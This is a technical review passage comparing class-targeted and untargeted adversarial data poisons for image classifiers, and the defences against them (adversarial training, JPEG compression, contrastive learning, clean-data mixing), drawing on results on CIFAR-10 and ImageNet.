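All four permutations did serious damage, so the advantage of a fixed mapping doesn't depend on one particular permutation. The swap between similar classes was the weakest, by about seven to nine points of clean accuracy. Untargeted poisons also tend to push images into similar classes, so part of their weakness on ImageNet might come from that similarity, even if mixing the targets didn't weaken them at all. The class-targeted ImageNet poison is some evidence against similarity as the main cause, since it removed nearly all accuracy even though its mapping paired many dog breeds with other dog breeds.

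Neither the five rules nor the four permutations include a fixed many-to-one mapping. This is the most important gap, because such a mapping would give each class a consistent target but make different classes share targets. If it worked as well as a permutation, consistency within each class would be enough, and the concentration account would be wrong. A full test would train ordinary victims on poisons with random targets per image, several targets per class, many-to-one mappings and various permutations, all crafted with the same loss and number of steps. An especially useful addition would assign targets at random in the proportions found in a real untargeted attack matrix. This would show how much of an untargeted poison's weakness comes from which classes its images end up in, and how much from the way the attack moves them there.

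### A different use of mutual information

Zhu and colleagues also explain poisons through mutual information, but between different variables. Let $X$ be a clean image, $X'$ its poisoned version and $g$ the part of the network that turns an image into internal features. They estimate $I(g(X),g(X'))$, which measures how much information the poisoned image's features give about the clean image's features, and find that effective poisons lower it. A fixed class mapping raises $I(T;Y)$, the information that the planted pattern gives about the label. The two findings are compatible, since a victim model that relies on a pattern that predicts the label may well retain less information about the original image.

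For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the estimated mutual information between features was 0.7122 with clean data, 0.6747 with random noise, 0.6400 with error-minimising noise and 0.5871 with an adversarial poison. Across the poisons tested, the fall in this estimate had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the fall in accuracy. However, a poison made from autoregressive noise, in which each pixel's perturbation depends on its neighbours', had a lower estimate than the adversarial poison (0.5622) but left the victim model with higher accuracy (17.41% compared with 11.21%). Mutual information between high-dimensional features is also hard to estimate, although four different estimators gave similar trends.

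Their theory suggests a possible link to the class mapping. If the poisoned features within each class have a roughly Gaussian distribution, an upper bound on $I(g(X),g(X'))$ decreases as their covariance $\Sigma_Y$ shrinks, with the other terms held constant. In other words, a poison should be stronger if it makes all the images of a class look alike to the network. The covariance within a class has two parts:

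$$\Sigma_Y=\mathbb{E}\big[\Sigma_{Y,T}\mid Y\big]+\mathrm{Cov}\big(\mu_{Y,T}\mid Y\big).$$

Here $\mu_{Y,T}$ and $\Sigma_{Y,T}$ are the mean and covariance of the features for images with label $Y$ and planted class $T$. The first term is the variation among images with the same label and planted class. The second comes from differences between planted classes, for example between cats with frog patterns and cats with dog patterns. A fixed mapping makes the second term zero, so it could lower the covariance, as long as it doesn't increase the first term.

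A many-to-one mapping would also make the second part zero, so if shared targets weaken a poison, a small covariance within each class can't be the whole explanation. The poison that Zhu and colleagues designed from their theory pulls the features of each class together and pushes those of different classes apart. Removing the term responsible for both effects raised the victim's CIFAR-10 accuracy from 9.95% to 51.65%. The connection to class mappings remains a conjecture, because they did not compare targeted and untargeted versions of the adversarial poison. Measuring the covariance for both versions would be an easy way to check it.

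## Is the advantage explained by how easily the perturbations can be separated?

Separability helps explain why adversarial poisons work, but it does little to explain why class-targeted ones often work better. On this account, a poison works when a very simple model could predict an image's label from the perturbation alone, whatever the perturbation means. Both kinds of poison nearly meet this condition. The measured difference in separability is small, and it was almost certainly measured in a setting where the two poisons work equally well.

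### Predicting the label without the picture

A linear model computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the input values and picks the class with the highest score. A dataset is linearly separable if such a model can classify every item correctly. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) fitted linear models to the perturbations of several poisons. They flattened each perturbation into a vector, scaled it to unit length and gave it the label of its image. They also fitted a small network with one hidden layer of 30 units. The table gives the training accuracies.

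| Input | Linear model | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| clean images | 49.9% | 70.1% |
| untargeted perturbations | 91.5% | 99.9% |
| class-targeted perturbations | 100% | 100% |
| error-minimising noise | 100% | 100% |

So the perturbations are much easier to classify than the pictures. Some of each figure may be due to memorisation, because the linear model has a weight for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. Liu and colleagues' 2026 paper on perturbation-induced linearization reports that a linear classifier is about 40% accurate on CIFAR-10, ten points below the training accuracy here. Memorisation of that size would not explain the 91.5% accuracy.

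Yu and colleagues also checked whether the crafting model's activation function caused the result. Most image networks use ReLU, which makes the output a piecewise linear function of the pixels and might pass that linearity on to the perturbations. ReLU is not the cause, because the linear model still reached 92.7% on untargeted perturbations and 100% on class-targeted ones when the crafting model used the smoother tanh function instead.

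### Why untargeted perturbations are still easy to classify

A linear model probably does so well on perturbations with no fixed target because they consistently move examples away from their true class, which creates a recognisable pattern.

A linear crafting model makes the point exactly. Suppose that it computes the logit of class $j$ as $\langle w_j,x\rangle$, where $w_j$ is a vector of weights. The untargeted attack then follows the gradient

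$$\sum_{j\neq y}p_j w_j-(1-p_y)w_y.$$

The second part always points away from the true class $y$. A second linear model can score each label $c$ by $-\langle w_c,\delta\rangle$. If the weight vectors are orthogonal and equally long, a perturbation along this gradient gives the true label a score proportional to $1-p_y$ and every other label a score proportional to $-p_c$. The true label therefore always scores highest, even if the attack spreads cat images over nine classes or pushes half the dataset towards the frog class.

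In a deep network, the direction that lowers the "cat" logit varies from one cat picture to another, and PGD keeps only the sign of each gradient component. These two facts could explain the missing 8.5 points. A class-targeted perturbation also contains the pattern of the target class, which is the same for all cats.

This calculation also qualifies the earlier information example, which counted only the planted class. A perturbation can reveal the label through the evidence it suppresses as well as the evidence it adds, and suppression can mislead a victim model too. If the model learns that suppressed cat evidence means "cat", the intact cat evidence in a clean cat image will count against that label. An untargeted poison could therefore do serious damage even when its targets are thoroughly mixed, which may partly explain why it works so well on CIFAR-10.

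### How much can the gap explain?

The untargeted perturbations were less linearly separable than the class-targeted ones, which matches the usual order of the poisons but doesn't fit the accuracy results for these settings. Yu and colleagues crafted the perturbations with the settings that do the most damage on CIFAR-10, which means a bound of 8/255. In Fowl and colleagues' tests in that setting, the untargeted poison left 6.25% accuracy and the class-targeted one left 7.25%, so the untargeted poison was no weaker.

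The victim seems to have learned little about real objects from the 8.5% of training images (about 4,250) whose perturbations the linear model misclassifies. If it had learned much from them, its accuracy would have been higher than 6.25%, since a victim trained on only 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images reached 82.30%. It may have learned the perturbations instead, because a two-layer network with 30 hidden units correctly classifies all but about 50 of the untargeted ones, and a ResNet-18 can represent far more complicated patterns.

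Comparisons with other poisons also suggest that easier separation doesn't make a poison stronger. The neural tangent generalisation attack, which crafts its perturbations using a mathematical approximation of very wide networks, and error-minimising noise are both 100% separable. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, they left a ResNet-18 with 33.29% and 19.93% accuracy respectively. The untargeted adversarial poison was the least separable of those they tested, and the strongest.

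The explanation could still apply to ImageNet, where the class-targeted advantage is largest. ImageNet has a thousand classes, many of them similar, so the traces of different true classes might overlap too much for a simple model to separate. No published study seems to have fitted a linear model to untargeted ImageNet perturbations, so this is a guess.

### Patterns that mean nothing

Yu and colleagues then reversed the test by building separable perturbations without a crafting model. They assigned each class a corner of a high-dimensional cube, drew random points around that corner, and turned each point into an image by expanding every coordinate into a block of 8 by 8 pixels. The resulting patterns look like faint coloured tiles, are unrelated to what the classes depict, and take seconds to make.

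A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 images with these patterns reached 13.54% accuracy. Accuracy was 9.0% on CIFAR-100 and 11.0% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where clean training gave 79.7%. In Wang and colleagues' test, the ordinary untargeted poison left CIFAR-100 accuracy at 42.7%, so meaningless patterns that are consistent within each class did far more harm there than real adversarial perturbations without a fixed target. This supports the idea that the class mapping helps by making the perturbations consistent.

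However, the synthetic patterns are weaker than a class-targeted poison. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested both on CIFAR-10, the patterns reduced accuracy to 25.75% and the class-targeted poison reduced it to 7.96%.

Yu and colleagues call linear separability a sufficient condition for a poison to succeed, and *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (2026), a review, repeats the claim. One of Yu and colleagues' experiments contradicts it. When they skipped the step that expands coordinates into blocks, the patterns were still separable by design, but the victim's accuracy stayed high. Their victims trained on randomly cropped and mirrored images, and cropping and mirroring disrupt a pattern of independent pixels. So the label must still be predictable from the perturbation after the victim's augmentation.

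### Shared and individual perturbations

Tao and colleagues ran the experiment that best separates consistency from meaning. They compared perturbations computed separately for each image with a single perturbation shared by the whole class, and also tried a random pattern for each class. The non-random perturbations either pushed images towards a fixed wrong class or strengthened the evidence for the true class. The table gives the clean test accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with perturbations bounded by 8/255. Training on unpoisoned data gave 94.62%.

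| Content of the perturbation | Individual | Shared by the class |
|---|---|---|
| fixed wrong class | 15.70% | 9.40% |
| true class | 61.35% | 13.58% |
| random | not tested | 10.12% |

A perturbation's meaning hardly matters when all images of a class share it, but matters a great deal when each image has its own. The three shared versions are within about four points of each other, and even a shared pattern that supports the correct answer ruins the model. In Fowl and colleagues' test, individual random noise did almost nothing.

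Both kinds of adversarial poison belong in the "individual" column because PGD computes a new perturbation for every image. Consistency alone can therefore be enough to make a poison work, but it probably isn't the whole reason class-targeted poisons work.

The true-class perturbations also raise a problem for the separability account. If an untargeted attack and a true-class attack start from the same point, their first steps are opposites, because one raises the loss on the true label and the other lowers it. A linear model that can classify one set of steps can therefore classify the other if the signs of its weights are flipped. Later steps need not be opposites, so the finished perturbations may not be equally separable, and Tao and colleagues did not measure their separability. But separability alone seems unlikely to explain why one of these attacks leaves more than 60% accuracy and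 the other can leave about 6%.

Meaningless patterns also lose their effect more easily. When Tao and colleagues added random noise to the images during training, accuracy rose from 10.12% to 27.56% under the shared random pattern, but only from 15.70% to 17.32% under the individual wrong-class perturbations. In a separate test that limited the perturbation's overall length, the random pattern had no effect on a DenseNet-121.

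### Poisons made with linear classifiers alone

If separability is what matters, a poisoner shouldn't need a deep crafting model. Liu and colleagues tested this in 2026 with a method that uses only a linear classifier $f$. They choose each perturbation $\delta$ to minimise

$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(\delta),y\big)+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x-\delta),u\big),$$

where $u$ gives every class the same probability and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the classifier's prediction is from $u$. The first term makes the label predictable from the perturbation. The second makes the altered picture uninformative to the linear classifier. The poisoner then releases $x-\delta$.

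With $\lambda=0.9$, the poison reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy from 92.11% to 12.77% on CIFAR-10, from 72.70% to 2.11% on CIFAR-100, and from 66.00% to 2.26% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. These results are close to those of class-targeted poisons.

Liu and colleagues also tested each term separately. A ResNet-18 reached 13.12% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with only the first term and 90.71% with only the second. The damage therefore comes from the link between perturbation and label, and hiding the evidence that a linear model uses is almost harmless by itself. The first term doesn't contain the image $x$, so on its own it should produce nearly the same perturbation for every image in a class, which would be very similar to the shared patterns of Tao and colleagues.

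The method doesn't fully separate consistency from wrong-class features, though. Because the linear classifier has learned from real images, $\delta$ contains evidence for the true class, and subtracting it pushes the image away from that class, as an untargeted attack on the linear classifier would. Starting from an untrained linear classifier is a better test, because its weights have no connection to real objects. Liu and colleagues report that this version still lowers accuracy substantially, but less reliably when the victim uses some kinds of augmentation.

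They propose that poisons work by making deep networks behave more like linear models. Their evidence is indirect. They attacked trained models with the fast gradient sign method, which is most effective when the loss changes almost linearly with the pixels, and treated a larger drop in accuracy as a sign of linearity. With a step of 1/255, accuracy dropped more for models trained on a half-poisoned dataset than for models trained on the clean half alone. The extra drop was 25.44 points for the class-targeted poison and 16.40 for their own. But a network that has learned to rely on tiny patterns would be easy to fool with tiny changes whether or not it was close to linear. Their own poison was designed to induce linearity, so its smaller drop also counts against the proposal.

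### A poison that a linear model cannot classify

Autoregressive noise shows that a poison can work without linear separability. A different rule for each class computes each pixel's perturbation from those of neighbouring pixels, starting from random values. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues fitted a linear model to these perturbations, it reached only 39.58% training accuracy, compared with 53.88% on clean images and 100% on class-targeted perturbations. The poison still reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 13.77%.

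A linear model probably fails here because a pattern and its negative can follow the same rule. Reversing the sign of every pixel also reverses the sign of a linear score, so if a pattern is evidence for a class, its negative is evidence against it. A convolutional network can detect the rule wherever it appears in the image. Liu and colleagues added perturbations from randomly chosen training images to clean test images, and a ResNet-18 trained on this poison predicted the perturbation's label 99.52% of the time. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggest that effective perturbations are "simple" rather than linearly separable, and note that a two-layer convolutional network can classify the autoregressive ones.

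Whether a perturbation counts as simple depends on the victim model and on whether that model can distinguish the perturbation from the image beneath it. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* points out that a scraper has only the perturbed images and can't extract the perturbations without the clean originals. The next table compares linear models fitted by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues with clean test accuracies measured by Zhu and colleagues. The two groups may have used slightly different versions of each poison.

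| Poison | Linear fit to perturbations | Linear fit to poisoned images | Two-layer network, clean test accuracy | ResNet-18, clean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 53.94% | 56.15% | 94.45% |
| error-minimising noise | 100% | 100% | 32.50% | 24.17% |
| neural tangent attack | 100% | 31.48% | 39.34% | 23.11% |
| class-targeted adversarial | 100% | 62.40% | 55.78% | 11.21% |
| autoregressive noise | 39.58% | 53.97% | 56.75% | 17.41% |

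Class-targeted perturbations are perfectly separable on their own, but when they are added to images, a linear model does only about eight points better than on clean images. This would explain why the poison hardly affects the two-layer network, which can't isolate the perturbation and so learns from the visible content. A ResNet-18 evidently can isolate it. The two linear columns don't predict the damage to the ResNet-18 well, and the neural tangent attack shows that they don't fully predict the damage to shallow networks either.

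Zhu and colleagues use similar evidence to argue that linear shortcuts are an incomplete explanation. Linear classifiers trained on the poisons they tested still reached over 30% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. They also describe adversarial poisons as hard to separate linearly, about as hard as clean data. This seems to contradict the 100% in Yu and colleagues' test, unless Zhu and colleagues mean the poisoned images rather than the perturbations.

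For one random pattern per class, *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* proves that the poisoned images themselves are linearly separable with a probability of at least

$$1-NC\left(2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/18}+e^{-d/32}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of images, $C$ the number of classes and $d$ the number of pixel values. The guarantee is empty for CIFAR-10. With ε = 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, the bound only rises above zero for images with more than 250,000 values, and CIFAR-10 images have 3,072. In practice, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found such images to be 100% separable anyway. The theorem doesn't cover adversarial poisons, whose perturbations differ from image to image.

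### Removing what a linear model finds

If a poison works through linear features, removing those features should make the data usable again. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained a linear model on the poisoned images, then subtracted from each image the components along the model's weight vectors. For CIFAR-10, this removes ten of the 3,072 dimensions.

The treatment raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 10.03% to 90.37% for one random pattern per class and from 25.75% to 87.99% for Yu and colleagues' synthetic patterns. It raised accuracy only from 7.96% to 14.74% for the class-targeted poison, so a scraper who can defeat separable patterns this way gains little against that poison.

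This doesn't prove that the linear part of the class-targeted perturbations is harmless. The weights that the linear model learned from images with these perturbations looked much like those it learned from clean images, so the treatment probably removed natural features and left most of the perturbation in place. The CIFAR-100 result is even harder to interpret because the treatment reduced accuracy on clean images by almost two thirds, to 26.78%. Accuracy under the class-targeted poison rose from 5.93% to 25.24%, nearly matching that reduced figure.

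### Does the victim stop learning?

A victim model that finds an easy pattern should soon have little left to learn. Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, looked for this effect by measuring how much a small change to each layer's parameters could alter the training loss. They counted parameters as learnable if the change in loss was above a threshold taken from a clean model, then divided the poisoned model's average count by the clean model's.

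For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the ratio was 0.187 with error-minimising noise and 0.343 with Yu and colleagues' synthetic patterns, but 1.639 with the class-targeted poison. Ye and colleagues conclude that a victim model trained on the class-targeted poison keeps learning wrong features instead of relying on a shortcut. This agrees with the feature-reweighting test, in which the victim model's inner layers became more useful throughout poisoned training.

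The contrast is less clear on their 100-class subset of ImageNet, where the ratio was 2.269 for the class-targeted poison but also high, at 1.796, for the synthetic patterns. Their class-targeted poison was also unusually weak on CIFAR-10, leaving 29.85% accuracy, compared with about 7% to 19% in other groups' results with ordinary augmentation. They did not test an untargeted poison, so we can't tell from the ratio whether a fixed class mapping changes how long the victim keeps learning.

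## When does the advantage shrink, vanish or reverse?

The class-targeted advantage reverses when the victim learns its features without labels. It disappears under the defences that restore most of the accuracy, and it shrinks to about two percentage points when 5% of the training images are clean. Researchers have usually tested only the class-targeted poison under these conditions. Few experiments compare the two poisons, and most of those use the strongly augmented recipe.

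### Learning without labels

Contrastive learning trains a network on unlabelled pictures. The training algorithm makes two random variants of each picture, called views, by cropping, mirroring and recolouring it. It then adjusts the network so that both views of a picture get similar internal features. In SimCLR, a widely used version, the loss for two views with features $u$ and $v$ is

$$-\log\frac{e^{u^\top v/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{u^\top v_k/\tau}},$$

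where τ is a constant and the sum covers $v$ and the features of the other pictures in the batch. The label $y$ does not appear. The trainer needs labels only afterwards, to fit one linear layer that turns the finished features into class scores.

A scraper whose supervised model has failed could try this instead, since it works almost as well on clean data. In 2024, Wang and colleagues tested four such algorithms on both ordinary poisons, using a ResNet-18 and a perturbation bound of 8/255. They fitted the final layer on the poisoned images too. The table gives clean test accuracy.

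| Training algorithm | CIFAR-10: clean data | Untargeted | Class-targeted | CIFAR-100: clean data | Untargeted | Class-targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| supervised | 95.5% | 9.6% | 9.5% | 77.4% | 42.7% | 3.2% |
| SimCLR | 91.3% | 41.5% | 48.4% | 63.9% | 11.1% | 25.6% |
| MoCo | 91.5% | 31.5% | 53.8% | 67.9% | 9.8% | 26.6% |
| BYOL | 92.3% | 44.0% | 53.0% | 63.7% | 10.1% | 26.1% |
| SimSiam | 90.7% | 42.8% | 51.1% | 64.4% | 14.0% | 28.8% |

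The untargeted poison is stronger in all eight contrastive tests, by 7 to 22 points on CIFAR-10 and 14 to 17 points on CIFAR-100. In supervised training, the two poisons tie on CIFAR-10, and the untargeted one is far weaker on CIFAR-100.

Which poison protects the data better therefore depends on which algorithms the scraper tries. A scraper who ran all five on CIFAR-10 and kept the best model would get 44.0% accuracy with the untargeted poison and 53.8% with the class-targeted one. On CIFAR-100, the class-targeted poison protects better, with 28.8% accuracy compared to 42.7% for the untargeted one, because supervised training gets around the untargeted poison.

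Wang and colleagues also looked at how the poisoned SimCLR networks represent clean and poisoned images. They scale each feature vector $g(x)$ to unit length and compute two losses. The alignment loss is the average squared distance between two views of the same image. The uniformity loss is

$$\mathcal{U}=\log \mathbb{E}\, e^{-2\lVert g(\pi(x))-g(\rho(z))\rVert^2}$$

for random images $x$ and $z$ and random augmentations $\pi$ and $\rho$. It is low when the features are spread evenly over the sphere. Each "gap" is the loss on clean images minus the loss on poisoned ones, so a large uniformity gap means that the network bunches clean images together more than poisoned ones.

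The alignment gaps are almost the same, 0.17 for the untargeted poison and 0.18 for the class-targeted one, but the uniformity gaps are 0.77 and 0.44. The untargeted poison creates a bigger difference between clean and poisoned features, which makes it harder for a linear layer fitted to poisoned features to work on clean ones. Across the 16 poisons in the comparison, the uniformity gap had a correlation of −0.88 with SimCLR accuracy. But it can't be the whole explanation, because another poison, designed to work with and without labels, had a uniformity gap of 0.76 and still left 48.1% accuracy, almost the same as the class-targeted poison.

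### Should a class mapping help here?

There is little reason to expect the advantage of class-targeted poisons to carry over to SimCLR. A fixed mapping from each class to a target class helps in supervised training because the planted pattern then predicts the label, but the SimCLR loss doesn't use labels.

This explains why the advantage would vanish, but not why the untargeted poison wins. One possible reason is that SimCLR has to tell the pictures in a batch apart. If all 5,000 cats have a frog pattern, the pattern doesn't help to distinguish one cat from another. Untargeted perturbations probably vary more within a class, which would make them a better cue for matching two views of the same picture. However, the untargeted poison leads by slightly more with BYOL (9.0 points) and SimSiam (8.3 points) than with SimCLR, and those two methods don't compare a picture with other pictures.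 They train the network to predict the features of one view from those of the other. Another reason may be that an untargeted attack keeps suppressing the evidence for the true class until the last step. Training a contrastive victim on a poison with a random target for each image would help to separate these explanations.

The final linear layer does use labels, so the mapping could still matter there. When Wang and colleagues fitted this layer on clean images, the adversarial poisons did less harm, which shows that the features still contained useful information about clean images. Some of the damage therefore arises in the labelled step. But the layer can fail just because clean features differ from poisoned ones, even if they don't resemble the features of one particular wrong class.

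Supervised contrastive learning is a useful check on the role of labels because it adds them to nearly the same procedure. It pulls together all images of a class instead of only two views of one image. Liu and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with the strongly augmented poisons, and accuracy was 54.53% with the untargeted version and 25.19% with the class-targeted one. With the four label-free algorithms, the same poisons left accuracies of 38% to 42% and 43% to 49%, respectively. The class-targeted poison was therefore more damaging only when training used labels, which is good evidence that the class mapping takes effect through the labels.

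### How secure is the reversal?

Untargeted poisons seem reliably stronger than class-targeted ones when both are strongly augmented, since two groups found this with all four label-free algorithms. Wang and colleagues also found it with SimCLR on four other architectures, where the untargeted lead ranged from 3.1 points on a ResNet-50 to 23.7 on a VGG-19. The lead depends on the size of the perturbation. At 2/255 neither poison had much effect, and accuracy was 87.1% with one and 87.0% with the other. At 4/255 accuracy was 59.8% with the untargeted poison and 66.6% with the class-targeted one.

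For the ordinary poisons, the evidence comes from one group, and a second group's results cast doubt on the size of the effect. Liu and colleagues found that the class-targeted poison left a SimCLR model with 75.33% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 27 points higher than in the table above. That discrepancy is almost four times the difference between the two poisons in the table. It has no obvious explanation, since the two groups' clean accuracies agree, as do their class-targeted results on CIFAR-100 (26.15% and 25.6%). Liu and colleagues left out the ordinary untargeted poison, so their results can't confirm or contradict the ranking.

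The class-targeted poison has little effect on contrastive learners on the ImageNet subsets. Wang and colleagues found that it lowered SimCLR accuracy only from 39.6% to 32.8% on Tiny-ImageNet and from 55.3% to 48.9% on Mini-ImageNet, although it lowered supervised accuracy to about 11% on both. They did not test the untargeted poison on these datasets, so the published results don't show which poison is stronger there. If the untargeted poison's advantage on CIFAR-100 carried over, it would be the better choice against someone who trains a contrastive learner on scraped images.

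### Adversarial training

Someone who scrapes data and keeps its labels can defend with adversarial training. In tests by Fowl and colleagues, a ResNet-18 trained on the class-targeted CIFAR-10 poison reached 83.01% accuracy with adversarial training, compared with 7.25% with ordinary training. In tests by Tao and colleagues, adversarial training raised accuracy under the class-targeted poison from 15.70% to 84.18%, one point below the 85.18% it gave on clean data. Neither group tested the defence on an ordinary untargeted poison.

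The defence works because the clean image is close to the poisoned one. The poisoner moved each colour value by at most ε, so the clean image $x$ lies within ε of $x+\delta$. When adversarial training looks for the worst image in that neighbourhood, $x$ is one of the candidates. For any classifier $f$,

$$\mathcal{L}(f(x),y)\ \le\ \max_{\lVert x'-(x+\delta)\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}(f(x'),y).$$

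Averaging over the data gives the bound that Tao and colleagues proved:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f,\mathcal{D})\ \le\ \mathcal{R}_{\text{adv}}(f,\widehat{\mathcal{D}}).$$

The left side is the expected loss on clean data, and the right side is the expected worst-case loss on poisoned data. Adversarial training lowers an approximation of the right side, which also limits the left side.

The bound holds for any perturbation within ε, with or without a class mapping, so the untargeted poison should also lose most of its effect. The bound doesn't predict equal accuracy under both poisons, because the worst-case loss that a network can reach may differ between them. It is useful only if that loss becomes small and stays small on new images.

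The scraper has to choose a neighbourhood size without knowing the poisoner's ε. If the neighbourhood is too small, it may exclude the clean image, and then the guarantee no longer applies, while one that is too large loosens the bound and reduces accuracy. A neighbourhood smaller than ε can still be enough. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, Tao and colleagues limited the poison's perturbation to an overall length of 0.5, and the best defence against a fixed-wrong-class poison used a neighbourhood with a radius of about 0.25.

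In their two-class model, an adversary who can move each feature by $2\eta$ can flip the reversed weak features back, so the best robust linear classifier ignores them and uses only the robust feature. Its accuracy on clean data therefore does not depend on the number of weak features, whereas accuracy after ordinary training keeps falling as that number grows.

The only direct comparison of the two poisons under adversarial training supports the prediction. With the strongly augmented recipe, Wang and colleagues measured 79.6% accuracy for the untargeted poison and 81.6% for the class-targeted one. The class-targeted poison led by 20.5 points without the defence but trailed by 2.0 with it, a gap that is probably too small to count as a real reversal.

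Adversarial training takes a lot of compute and greatly reduces accuracy on ImageNet. Fowl and colleagues cite a ResNet-50 whose accuracy on clean data fell from 76.13% to 47.91%. An ordinarily trained ResNet-18 still reaches 45.07% with the untargeted ImageNet poison at 4/255, so a scraper might gain little from adversarial training. The scraper could gain much more against the class-targeted poison, which reduces accuracy to 3.57%.

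### Compression and augmentation

Fowl and colleagues also tried defences that need less computation on the class-targeted CIFAR-10 poison. Gaussian smoothing, which blurs the images, gave 11.94% accuracy. Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, gave 15.86%, and Cutmix, which pastes a patch of one image into another, gave 10.09%. Cutting out patches gave 8.11%, and adding random noise gave 6.55%, slightly below the undefended result. The most effective was a training method that clips the gradients and adds noise to them, which gave 24.61%. Mixup probably fails because it blends the perturbations in the same proportions as the labels, so the pattern still predicts the label. Again, they did not test the untargeted poison.

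JPEG compression works much better. It discards fine detail that people hardly notice, and small perturbations depend heavily on that detail. Wang and colleagues found that JPEG compression raised accuracy under the ordinary class-targeted poison from 9.5% to 84.6%. Converting the images to greyscale raised it only to 11.4%, presumably because the perturbations also change brightness, which greyscale preserves.

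They ran the same defences on both strongly augmented poisons. In the next table, a positive difference means that the class-targeted poison was stronger.

| Defence | Untargeted, strong augmentation | Class-targeted, strong augmentation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 29.7% | 9.2% | 20.5 |
| greyscale | 23.8% | 9.1% | 14.7 |
| UEraser | 81.8% | 64.7% | 17.1 |
| UEraser-Max | 85.8% | 79.5% | 6.3 |
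| JPEG | 84.0% | 84.3% | −0.3 |
| AVATAR | 86.6% | 88.0% | −1.4 |
| adversarial training | 79.6% | 81.6% | −2.0 |

UEraser distorts the training images with strong random augmentations and favours the variants with high loss. UEraser-Max applies this selection more thoroughly. AVATAR uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove the perturbations before training.

The advantage persists when a defence leaves a usable part of the perturbation in place. UEraser is the clearest example. It restores much of the accuracy under both poisons but leaves a 17.1-point gap between them. JPEG, AVATAR and adversarial training remove or neutralise so much of the perturbation that the choice of target class hardly matters. The remaining loss of accuracy under these three may come mostly from the defences themselves.

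Defences can also change which poison works better in contrastive learning. With SimCLR, adding random noise widened the untargeted poison's lead from 6.8 to 14.4 points, while Gaussian blur put the class-targeted poison ahead by 2.2 points.

A more recent defence, from *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (Dang, Sura and Xiong, 2026), learns which augmentations to use. It first trains a network on poisoned data until the network relies on the poison. It then uses gradients to find combinations of up to 18 image operations that raise this network's loss, with a penalty for changing the picture too much. Dang, Sura and Xiong chose the augmentations using error-minimising noise and then applied them to other poisons. For a ResNet-50 trained on class-targeted CIFAR-10 images, the learned augmentations gave 83.17% accuracy, randomly chosen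 ones 83.54% and UEraser 89.10%. Learning the augmentations brought no benefit here, but all three defences recovered most of the accuracy.

Dang and colleagues suggest that the learned augmentations carry over from error-minimising noise to the class-targeted poison because both perturbations are linearly separable. If so, the augmentations might carry over less well to untargeted perturbations, which a linear model classifies less accurately. They did not test an untargeted poison, so this is a guess.

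Poisoners have responded by building on the fixed mapping. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*, use the same kind of label shift as the original class-targeted poison. They compute the pixel perturbations against several pretrained networks and also shift the red, green and blue values of every image in a class by amounts chosen for that class. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy under seven defences was lower with their poison than with twelve earlier poisons. The colour shifts and the additional networks may be responsible, and the method has no untargeted version for comparison, so this result doesn't show that the mapping makes a poison harder to remove.

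### A few clean images

Clean training images weaken both poisons quickly. Besides the CIFAR-10 test with a clean tenth, Fowl and colleagues tried larger clean shares and repeated the experiment on ImageNet:

| Clean share | CIFAR-10, clean part only | CIFAR-10, with poison | ImageNet, clean part only | ImageNet, with poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.30% | 85.34% | 45.18% | 47.81% |
| 20% | 87.90% | 88.23% | 53.48% | 54.24% |
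| 50% | 92.48% | 92.20% | 62.79% | 61.20% |
| 80% | 93.90% | 93.65% | 64.65% | 63.95% |

The poisoned images help slightly when clean images are scarce and hurt slightly when clean images are more plentiful. The poison was probably untargeted, because the paper marks class-targeted results in its other tables but not in these.

Leaving a small share of the images clean has a surprisingly large effect. Suppose a class-targeted poison perturbs cats toward frogs and a tenth of the images are clean. CIFAR-10 then has about 4,500 cats with added frog patterns and 500 clean frogs with natural ones. A model that treated every frog pattern as a sign of "cat" would be right on nine-tenths of these images. But to fit the other 500, it has to learn what distinguishes a real frog from a perturbed cat, and the visible animal is an obvious difference.

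Wang and colleagues provide the only direct comparison, again with the strongly augmented recipe:

| Clean share of CIFAR-10 | Supervised: untargeted | Supervised: class-targeted | SimCLR: untargeted | SimCLR: class-targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 29.7% | 9.2% | 32.3% | 39.1% |
| 5% | 84.2% | 82.1% | 74.2% | 76.8% |
| 10% | 89.2% | 86.6% | 79.9% | 82.1% |
| 20% | 91.2% | 89.8% | 83.9% | 85.5% |

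Each poison keeps its lead in the setting where it was stronger, but the lead shrinks to between one and three points. Poisoning every image then matters more to a data owner than choosing the better poison.

Clean images of other classes help the model much less. Fowl and colleagues protected the photographs of 50 people in a face-recognition dataset and left those of 10,525 others unaltered, so the model had no clean pictures of the protected people. The class-targeted poison reduced accuracy on those 50 people from 86% to 8%, while error-minimising noise reduced it to 16%. There is no untargeted result for this experiment either.

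### Victims that start from a pretrained network

Many people build an image classifier by fine-tuning a network already trained on a large dataset, rather than training one from scratch on their own images. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li and colleagues showed that fine-tuning weakens several other poisons, but they didn't test class-targeted or untargeted adversarial poisons.

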